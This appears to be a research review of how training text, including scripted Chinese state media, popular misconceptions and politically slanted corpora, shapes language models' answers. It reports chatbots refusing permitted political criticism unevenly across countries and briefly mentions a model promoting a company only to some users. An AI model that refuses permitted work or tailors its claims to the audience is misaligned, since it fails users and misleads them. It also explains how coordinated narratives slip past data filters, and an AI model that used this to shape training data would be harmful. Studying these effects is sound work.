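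Models did favor the correct solution over one consistent false rule, at 55.6% with 86 million parameters and 62.6% with 3.5 million. This single rule was the simplest version in an experiment that varied how many constants a false rule contains. Unlike the other consistent rules, it leaves the rest of the worked solution correct. Krestnikov has no measured explanation beyond that, so it remains unclear which properties of a false rule keep training from filtering it out.

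### From false rules to coordinated narratives

A coordinated narrative is more like a consistent false rule than random noise. If a government issues a false death toll for a bridge collapse and hundreds of outlets reprint it, as Chinese state media do with scripted news, every copy contains the same error. Careless reporters working separately would give many different tolls. Krestnikov suggests that coordinated errors would also get past data filters that check for diversity.

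The parallel is loose, since a false death toll is a single fact, while a false rule produces answers to new problems. The two sides of a real dispute also rarely publish equally often, and a false account may contradict other text, such as hospital records. Krestnikov has a little evidence that such contradictions matter. Adding steps that checked answers against other types of problem raised the correct solution's success rate in paired comparisons from 47% to 71% in the smallest models, and from 51% to 60.5% in the largest, though Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share. All these models are tiny by commercial standards, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

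Krestnikov did not test for belief either. Models trained on a consistent false rule split their probability about evenly between true and false answers, even on problems outside the training data. They had apparently learned to apply the false rule rather than just recite solutions, but they applied the true rule just as readily. Andreas's encyclopedia network had similarly learned two incompatible accounts. Nobody argued with Krestnikov's models or looked inside them for a difference between the two rules.

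### TruthfulQA and common misconceptions

Popular misconceptions are also consistent errors, because people who hold them tend to give the same wrong answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The questions are designed to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest gave the true but useless answer that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light.

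The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, against 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful, as we would expect if models imitate their training text, because larger models learn that text better, including its mistakes. But the questions might simply have been confusing, especially since Lin and colleagues had dropped many that GPT-3 consistently got right. To check, they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions, so the wording alone does not explain the failures.

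That trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that even base models seem to improve with size. Base models still do substantially worse than chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from post-training. A logic task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) shows a similar reversal. In most model families, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly zero as size increased, which the paper attributes to larger models imitating human reasoning mistakes, but GPT-4 was almost perfect.

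High scores on TruthfulQA may partly reflect how people wrote the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. TruthfulQA's creators then released a version with one correct and one incorrect answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reached 68.9% on that version, also without the questions, using six surface features such as length and the number of negations. True answers to questions about misconceptions often contain a "no" or a "not".

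Base models' ability to tell truths from misconceptions fluctuates during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies from the pretraining of two openly documented model families. The prompt labelled obvious claims as true or false, then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. The models' success rose and fell sharply from one copy to the next, as they switched between favouring claims that are true and claims that merely sound true. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026) found that different models often make the same mistakes, so taking their majority answer does not solve the problem.

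### Truthful and untruthful groups of speakers

Researchers can often read the truth of a statement from a model's internal state, which would be odd if next-word training only copied frequencies. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models learn which speakers tend to be right. No source is right about everything, but accurate ones may share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could group them, work out from a prompt which group is likely to be writing, and answer accordingly.

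They tested this on Alpaca, an early chat model. A probe applied to the question alone predicted whether its answer would be truthful, with at most about 70% accuracy. Training Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its truthfulness on unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training it on false answers cut this to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia did not improve truthfulness.

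The possibility that Alpaca learned to answer "no" more often weakens the evidence from its rise to 74%. Joshi and colleagues recognised this risk and tested a different set of misconceptions. On these, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful training lowered it to 31%. There is therefore better evidence that a model can switch to an untruthful way of answering than to a truthful one.

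They also built an arithmetic corpus with a label before each equation naming its speaker. Every operator had a "true" meaning and a "false" one. When some speakers were mostly truthful on all operators and others mostly untruthful, the model applied each group's habits even to an operator it had never seen a given speaker use. When speakers did not fall into such groups, the model gave mostly false answers on the unseen operator for a speaker who had been truthful on all the others, apparently because the most similar speaker in its training data was wrong about that operator.

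Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from the model's internal state before it wrote either. The model seems to have worked out both and picked one to suit the speaker, so a false answer did not mean it lacked the true one. But the researchers chose at random which meaning of an operator to call true. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to distinguish groups of speakers, but not that it can tell which group is right.

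A government news agency also writes formally, so a model might group it with accurate sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models prompts containing conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers over that from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. The study tested conflicts in prompts, not in training data, but if training works similarly, state media could benefit from both their official status and the number of outlets that reprint them.

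## Chinese state media in the training data of commercial chatbots

Chinese state media have both of these advantages. The Communist Party's Publicity Department scripts some news stories and directs newspapers to print them, and other websites then copy the wording. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this text into training data and looks for its effects on commercial chatbots. Because companies reveal little about how they train these systems, the researchers ran six studies. They consider no single study decisive, but argue that state influence is the best explanation of all six results together.

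The researchers started with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries officially approved news.

### State text in a public web corpus

The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, a public training corpus of web pages with about 189 million documents in Chinese. The researchers scored the similarity of documents from 0 to 1 by the five-word sequences they shared, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. Two assistants read a sample of pairs to check this cut-off. Even among pairs just above it, one assistant judged that 86% showed copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

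More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus, matched. Among documents with political keywords, such as the names of leaders and institutions, the rate ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. The 20% share in the invented example of a government programme is therefore near the top of this range, although most matching documents share only some passages with state media.

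Waight and colleagues report that documents matching state text outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio counts passages of state text copied on any site, but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they used the same method to search for text shared with Wikipedia, the ratio was 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked every such site would still train on most of the copied text.

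### Memorised phrases

Nobody outside the companies knows whether their training data resembles CulturaX, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised state media. The researchers picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated text from the rest of the corpus, and a similar number typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model completed it almost exactly.

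Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. The state phrases were also less predictable on average, so the models probably did not just guess the endings. The result is good evidence that this wording was in the models' training data. It does not show how much state text the data contained, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise.

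The researchers have since repeated several of their studies on newer models and put the results on a companion website. Its *Memorization Evidence* page reports higher rates for newer and larger models. Part of the increase could come from changes in the method. The newer models could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 64 for the older ones, and the scoring now accepts a match anywhere in the reply. But models still complete state phrases more often than ordinary ones, and these changes do not explain that difference.

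### Training a model on scripted news

Memorising a phrase need not change a model's answers to political questions. To test whether state media can do that, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions, each trained on a different set of Chinese documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
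- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- general web text from CulturaX, without any documents that matched state media

The researchers saved a copy of each version after every 6,400 documents and trained all the copies to answer questions, using the same English instructions. They then used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the instruction training.

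After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. This figure does not measure how much more favourable the answers were, but one set of answers from the models trained on 64,000 documents gives some idea.

| Additional training text | Answer in Chinese to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
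| None | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, it is a unitary state led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

All three sets of documents made the model more favourable, so some of the effect comes from training on Chinese text in general. Scripted news had the largest effect, even compared with state-controlled news on the same topics. Waight and colleagues suspect that consistent phrasing makes an idea easier for a model to learn. That would fit the arithmetic experiments, in which training filtered out random errors better than consistent ones.

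The experiment probably overstates what the same articles would do in a commercial model. Text added late in training tends to affect a model more, and the experiment added the scripted news after all the original pretraining. Llama 2 also had little other Chinese text to counteract it. The researchers present the result as a plausible mechanism and say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

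### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from Chinese state media, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, because a question in Chinese makes text from Chinese sources more likely. For the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language, without knowing which answer was originally Chinese. On questions about China, the assistants judged the originally Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other topics the figure was 52.8%, no different from chance.

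The researchers then used AI judges to test more models on 828 questions about six countries. On China, the judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to the country 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Statistical corrections based on human ratings barely changed the results.

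The fifth study found the same lean with questions from real users. It used 822 Chinese-language prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The researchers also found that half the requests in WildChat's Chinese-language political conversations were for text to use in schoolwork or a job. A slanted answer may therefore end up in an essay whose readers don't know that a chatbot wrote it or where the chatbot learned its wording.

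Models might also be more positive about everything when they write in Chinese. Lim and Röttger (2026) give evidence on this from two American and two Chinese models in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news, then asked each model to write letters, reports, stories and other texts about them. Each model received 36,000 prompts. Each figure below is the percentage of supportive responses minus the percentage of critical ones.

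| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +12 | +19 | −22 | +13 |
| Llama-3.3 | +3 | +8 | −28 | −11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −6 | −14 | −18 | +23 |
| Qwen-3 | −6 | −16 | −14 | +28 |

A general tendency to be more positive in Chinese explains little of the language gap on China. The American models were somewhat more positive about US issues in Chinese, but their shift on China issues was several times as large. Even the smaller shift may not reflect general positivity, since the list of US issues includes topics such as China's panda diplomacy. The two Chinese models were more critical on US issues in Chinese.

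State media is harder to separate from everything else that differs between the Chinese and English web. Many people in China may write favorably about their country without being told to, and censors remove criticism written by others. Waight and colleagues count censorship as part of state media control, but the language gap alone cannot show how much of it comes from scripts, censorship or ordinary patriotism.

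### Thirty-seven countries

If state control matters, the gap should be larger where governments control the press more tightly. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries other than China, each with a main language that has at least 70% of its speakers in that country. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English, then compared the gap between the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index.

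In countries with less press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed almost no gap, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o tended to be somewhat less favourable in the local language. The trend disappeared when the researchers asked about China or the United States in the same languages, so it does not come from some languages producing more flattering text in general. The trend generally held when they compared the local language with Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

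This is still a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways. Chatbots may also avoid criticising certain governments because of how companies train them to behave. In the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) describes tests in which Meta's independent Oversight Board asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make any of five protest flyers about Xi Jinping but made all five about Donald Trump.

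A general reluctance to criticise Xi would probably not explain the language gap, because it should affect both languages. It could explain the gap only if a model were more reluctant in one language than in the other.

A more serious limitation is that nobody has a commercial model trained without the effects of state media for comparison. Waight and colleagues also say their two collections capture only some of the state's direct intervention and almost none of its indirect effects. Their match rates are therefore probably too low, and the articles they used to train Llama are more tightly controlled than state-influenced text as a whole.

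The six studies do not show that China set out to influence chatbots. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a plain-language account published by Good Authority, the researchers say they have no evidence that governments have tried to do this, but they expect governments to try in future.

### Newer models

The models tested in the paper were largely out of use by the time it appeared. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion site, repeats the language comparison on nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese. The researchers left out questions that a model refused in either language, because a judge usually rates a refusal as less favourable than a real answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions, so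 their results cover a narrower set of topics.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had only a small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer winning 59% of comparisons, but its English answers were already very favourable to China. *Cross-Model Audit* describes a comparison of different models' answers in the same language, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both English and Chinese. A language gap is therefore a poor measure of slant in a model that leans the same way in every language. Some Chinese models may do this because their developers train them to avoid or recite certain things.

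The pattern across countries also held for GPT-5.5. *Cross-National Audit* reports similar results for newer models in general, again excluding refused questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions in that test and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so a comparison between these two models may partly reflect which questions each model answered.

Companies could remove the language gap by translating every question into English before the model answers. Waight and colleagues note that this would hide the influence of powerful institutions on training data without removing it.

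### What two different answers say about belief

None of the six studies tested whether the models believed their answers. The judges decided which answer was more favourable, and nobody checked whether the models used the favourable account in other tasks, defended it when challenged or represented it internally as true.

The language gap seems at first to be evidence against belief in the model. If translating a question changes a model's assessment of a government, it is hard to say that the model has a single belief about that government. The mixture formula explains the change without assuming any belief.

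But two answers can differ in tone without contradicting each other. A model might mention economic growth when asked in Chinese and press censorship when asked in English, while treating both as real in both languages. A judge would rate the Chinese answer as more favourable, so the 84.0% figure for GPT-4o could include many pairs that differ in emphasis but not in what the model treats as true.

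The answers about autocracy appear to contradict each other, but the disagreement may be partly about words. As the Chinese Communist Party uses the term, a "people's democracy" does not require competitive elections. A model that uses the term this way could call China a democracy and still give the same account as its English-speaking critics of how the country chooses its leaders.

If beliefs belong to a persona or to a single conversation, a model's Chinese-speaking assistant may believe something that its English-speaking assistant does not. The model that promoted Bird Labs only to business customers is some evidence for this kind of split.

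The way models store information could have a similar effect. Waight and colleagues cite research that found regions of a model's weights that matter mainly for particular groups of languages. They also cite work that found models answer factual questions more consistently across two languages when the languages share more vocabulary. A model may therefore fail to use in English something it learned in Chinese, even if the fact has nothing to do with politics. A bilingual person who learned the fact in Chinese could normally report it in English, so inconsistency between languages is weaker evidence that a model lacks a belief than that a person does.

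The Llama experiment suggests that this separation is incomplete. Training on scripted news in simplified Chinese also made answers more favourable in other languages, including English. Outside simplified Chinese, the effect was strongest in traditional Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, the same order as their token overlap with simplified Chinese. The model may have learned a belief about China, but a tendency attached to shared written characters could also produce this order.

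The retrained Llama models would be good for testing whether a model believes its slanted output, because the researchers know exactly what text they added. An experimenter could ask one of them, in Chinese and in English, whether an opposition party will win China's next national election. A model that calls China a democracy but gives the opposition no chance has probably learned only the label. If it forecasts a competitive election in Chinese but not in English, and defends both forecasts when challenged, it would be much more plausible that its beliefs depend on the language.

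### How much state media web data contains

Governments supply training text in many languages besides Chinese. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched two large public training corpora, FineWeb and FineWeb-2, for pages from state media websites. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million if pages that web crawlers collected more than once are counted only once. It includes both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content the government controls.

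State media make up 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages. Controlled outlets supply around 60% of the state media pages in each of these languages. Li and colleagues also label Radio Free Asia, which the United States funds, as controlled, so the controlling government is not always in a place where people speak the language. State media make up 7.7% of Norwegian Nynorsk pages, but all of those pages come from independent broadcasters.

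For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, about an eighth of what Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. The main reason is probably that Li and colleagues counted pages on state media's own websites, while Waight and colleagues looked for copied text anywhere. If copying is as common in other languages, WorldStateMedia also understates the amount of state-written text in those languages.

In English, controlled outlets went from 39% of state media pages in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period, so controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%. Much of the late rise in their share of state media pages came from independent publishers blocking web crawlers. Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, which puts Voice of America in the controlled group throughout. With 2022 labels, the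 share rose from 33% to 82%.

### Slant that arrives through search

A chatbot can also pick up slant after training. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt before the model answers. A state media article retrieved this way can shape the answer without changing the model's weights, and its influence ends when the system stops retrieving it.

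Li and colleagues tested this by asking four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. They asked in the languages of the countries involved and sometimes added state media articles to the prompt. Russian outlets, for example, write in English that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it.

In one version, a question in a given language came with articles only from that country's outlets. This made the answers differ more between languages, and English articles aimed at foreign readers had a larger effect than articles in the country's own language. The English articles may be more one-sided, or English text may influence models more, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

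When the researchers instead mixed articles from all the countries claiming a territory, the answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with the reference answers. Retrieving Wikipedia articles usually improved the scores, as expected, since the reference answers came from Wikipedia. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, and newer models may handle conflicting sources better.

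*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a test of 11 leading chatbots by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. The chatbots repeated false pro-China claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. NewsGuard attributes the gap to the different sources and systems that the chatbots rely on in each language. The test used only ten claims, and when a chatbot can search the web, an outside tester may not be able to tell whether a slanted answer came from training, a search result or both.

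The two routes require different tests of belief. A chatbot that repeats a claim only when a state media article is in the prompt may just be summarising the article. If it makes the claim with search switched off, the claim must come from the model itself, and a researcher can then test whether the model uses and defends it.

### Filtering Russian propaganda

One way to reduce slant is to remove slanted text before training. The Latvian company Tilde did this with Russian text when it built TildeOpen, an open model for 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps. Tilde first removed websites on blacklists of propaganda sources, including sites that Latvia's media regulator has restricted. The remaining Russian text still contained strongly anti-Western content and propaganda against Ukraine, so Tilde used a program to sort the documents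 into 200 topics and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people. This second step removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Most copies of the Chinese state text were on sites that no list of official outlets would include, which is a reason to go beyond a blacklist. But a filter based on topics removes every view on those topics. It could delete a Russian journalist's report criticising the invasion of Ukraine and a Russian historian's account of Stalin's terror along with a defence of the invasion, because all three use much of the same vocabulary. Bergmanis and colleagues applied the topic filter only to Russian text, so the model could still learn about the war from Ukrainian, Polish or English text, along with any slant in that text.

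Choosing what to filter is therefore a choice of viewpoint, even if the developer has good reasons for it. Filtering nothing favours whoever publishes the most text and makes it free to copy. A developer could instead keep the documents and label their sources, much as Gao and colleagues put web addresses in front of theirs, so that the model learns who tends to say what. The labels would have to identify the original author, because the web address of a site that reprints a government script doesn't show that the government wrote it.

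## Left-leaning documents and the policy stances of models

Training text can lean politically even when no government has scripted it. Many studies have found that language models give left-leaning answers to political questions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. They examined OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2-11B and Pythia-12B, three models whose training corpora are public and do not overlap.

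### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

The corpora are too large to classify in full, so Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which goes through a dataset once and gives every document the same chance of ending up in the sample. They excluded code, mathematics and non-English text, leaving about 145,000 to 474,000 documents per dataset. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the researchers used the other model's label. If one model labelled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

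The last column of the table gives the correlation between the policy stances in each dataset and those of the model trained on it.

| Dataset | Model and stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left per right | Correlation with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
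| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset, most of all in the post-training data, although that data contains less political text overall. The real imbalance may be larger, because when tested on news articles rated by human annotators, the two models together found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

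They also gave a political label to 14% of the neutral news articles. The error rate on ordinary web pages is probably much lower, but even a low rate would matter because only about 5% of pretraining documents received a political label.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets with a known lean. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents in the three datasets that record web addresses. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left. If every outlet had contributed equally, the figure would have been 79%.

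### How the stance score works

Ceron and colleagues measured the models' own stances with 239 statements from voting advice applications, which help voters in seven European countries find a party that agrees with them. One statement is that childcare should be free for all parents at least three days a week. Agreeing with it counts as support for an expanded welfare state, one of eight policy issues in the study.

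A model might agree with a statement only because of how someone phrased it. The researchers therefore used six versions of each statement: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 different instructions, which made 72 wordings, and sampled 30 answers to each, or 2,160 answers per statement. The score of model m on policy p is

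Stance(p, m) = (1 / |J_p|) × Σ a(p, j) × r(m, j)

where the sum runs over J_p, the statements that bear on the policy. The response r(m, j) lies between −1 for disagreement and 1 for agreement, and a(p, j) is 1 if agreeing with the statement supports the policy and −1 if it opposes it.

Suppose a model supports free childcare in 2,052 of its 2,160 answers, counting disagreement with the negated and opposite versions of the statement as support. Its score on that statement is 0.9. If it supports free childcare in 1,100 answers and opposes it in 1,060, the score is about 0.02, because the answers cancel out. A model whose stance changes with the wording therefore scores near zero.

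A model that answers at random also scores near zero, and so does one that, over a whole policy issue, always supports one statement and always opposes another. The reversed versions do not fully cancel a tendency to agree. A model that agreed with all six versions would support the statement four times and oppose it twice, scoring 0.33 if every version counts equally.

All versions of OLMo 3 leaned the same way on each issue. They supported welfare, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and opposed free-market economics, restrictive migration policy and budget cuts. Most models had only weak stances on law and order. Base models were less consistent than post-trained ones, and Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues.

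Another language model judged whether documents in the training data supported or opposed each policy. The score is the number in support minus the number opposed, divided by their sum. In the Pile, 1,061 sampled documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.54. For restrictive migration policy, 459 were in support and 533 were opposed, which gives −0.07.

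### What a correlation over eight issues can show

The average correlation between data and model scores was r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Each correlation is based on only eight points, one per issue. For Falcon2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it runs from −0.09 to 0.93, so there may be no relationship.

A high correlation is also easy to get with these particular issues. Supporting a policy is a left-leaning position on four of them and a right-leaning position on the other four. If a corpus and a model both lean left, both will tend to have high scores on the left-leaning policies and low scores on the right-leaning ones. In this invented example, the model's order within each group is exactly the reverse of the corpus's:

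| | Left-leaning policies | Right-leaning policies |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | −0.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 |
| Model | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2 |

The correlation is still 0.81. Much of the 0.88 may therefore reflect the single fact that both the data and the models lean left.

The result also cannot show which corpus a model learned from. The stances in the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it never saw almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues state that they found an association, and that changing the data might not change the model proportionally.

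They argue that the match between data and model is already there after pretraining, since post-training raised the correlation only slightly. But a correlation doesn't measure how strong the stances are. If post-training doubled all of OLMo 3's scores, the correlation would stay the same.

### The case for post-training

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, conclude that the partisan pattern comes mainly from post-training. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on questions from a large survey of American voters, and scored the answers on a scale derived from the voters' own. In 2022, strong Democrats averaged about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about +4.

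Two of the three base models scored near the centre. All three tuned versions scored around −2.75 on the 2022 questions, close to the score of strong Democrats. Post-training moved Qwen 2.5 left by 3.4 points, Falcon 3 by 2.9 and Llama 3.1 70B by 1.0. Llama moved least because its base model was already at −1.73, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that pretraining contributes little.

The two studies have no model in common and differ in almost every other respect.

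| | Ceron and colleagues | Aldahoul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models with both base and post-trained versions | OLMo 3 7B | Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Questions | Statements for European voters | Survey questions for American voters |
| Prompt | 72 wordings per statement | "Pretend you are a U.S. voter" |
| Answer used | Average of 2,160 | Most common of 10 |
| Meaning of zero | Equal support and opposition | Near the middle of American voters |

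The prompt could explain much of the disagreement. A base model predicts text, so if someone asks it to play an American voter, a good prediction is what American voters tend to say. Such answers would put it near the middle of this scale even if its corpus leaned left. Aldahoul and colleagues found that chat models mostly gave similar answers without the role-play, but the role-play may affect base models more.

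Base models also often answer survey questions without regard to their content. Aldahoul and colleagues dropped Mistral Nemo because its base version always chose the first option. A model can therefore appear moderate because its answers don't follow a consistent political view. In line with this, the base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans.

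The method does not fully explain where the Qwen and Falcon base models ended up, though. Taking the most common of ten answers tends to exaggerate a small lean, so if these models had leaned slightly left on every question, they should have ended up further from the centre.

The findings are compatible if pretraining produces a weak lean that post-training strengthens. Aldahoul and colleagues allow for this, writing that post-training introduced the pattern or substantially amplified it. Running their survey on successive versions of OLMo 3 would be a good way to test this, because the model's pretraining and post-training data are both public.

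Bladon and Bent (2026) ran into a similar difficulty with national slant in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They gave seven pairs of base and chat models short accounts of disputes between two countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral on China, while the chat version favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from its developer's home country, though that count alone could be due to chance.

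The slant in a Chinese chatbot may therefore come as much from post-training as from state media in its training data. But Bladon and Bent cannot say in general whether post-training creates a preference or only lets their test detect an existing one. One Mistral base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%, so its preference between them means very little.

### Post-training is also training on text

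Even if post-training is the main source of the slant, training text may still be the cause. The example answers used to post-train OLMo 3 are the most lopsided of the six datasets Ceron and colleagues examined.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same base models on one of two sets of example answers and tracked their stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. One set, WildChat, contains real conversations with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot often avoided taking sides. Training on it raised a small Llama 3 model's average probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on the other set, Alpaca, made the same model more likely to support immigration but barely changed its probability of a neutral answer.

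Later training on human preferences usually changed these stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues suggest this is because the preferred and rejected answers in common preference datasets tend to take the same position, so a model learns little from them about which position to take.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* provides more direct evidence that political text can change a model's lean. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) measured how often models accepted arguments from simulated left-wing and right-wing users defending the same position. For example, both users might oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it extends the power of the state. Models accepted the left-wing user's arguments more often.

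The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3 on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Both sets covered the same 52,304 subjects. The 8-billion-parameter model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from the left-wing user than from the right-wing one after training on Wikipedia, and 1.2 points less likely after training on Grokipedia. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 8.6 points with Wikipedia and 0.1 with Grokipedia.

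Only the encyclopedia differed, so the text must have caused the change. Text added this late in training, like the scripted news that researchers added to Llama 2, probably has more effect than it would in ordinary pretraining. The experiment also measured which arguments a model accepts from others, and a model could become more open to right-wing arguments without changing what it says unprompted.

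### A partisan direction inside Llama

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for political slant in the activations of one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the model and trained a classifier at each layer to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones, the way researchers train a truth probe. At layer 18 the classifier's AUC was 0.945. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time, partly because many tweets aren't about politics.

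The classifier's weights define a direction in the model's activations. Tam pushed the activations along this direction, towards either party, while the model continued 150 prompts. The continuation of "Medicare for All would" described universal coverage and a fairer system after a push to the left, and "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. The push also changed advice on where to live, from cities such as Portland and Seattle to cities such as Omaha and Tulsa, but not advice on which car to buy.

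Removing the direction worked less well. The model then wrote a bland biography of Bernie Sanders but still called Medicare for All a step backwards for patients. Pushing the activations did not always reverse the model's position either. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way the activations were pushed, quoting a Democratic senator in one case and listing medical charities in the other. Tam gives examples but does not report how often each kind of change occurred.

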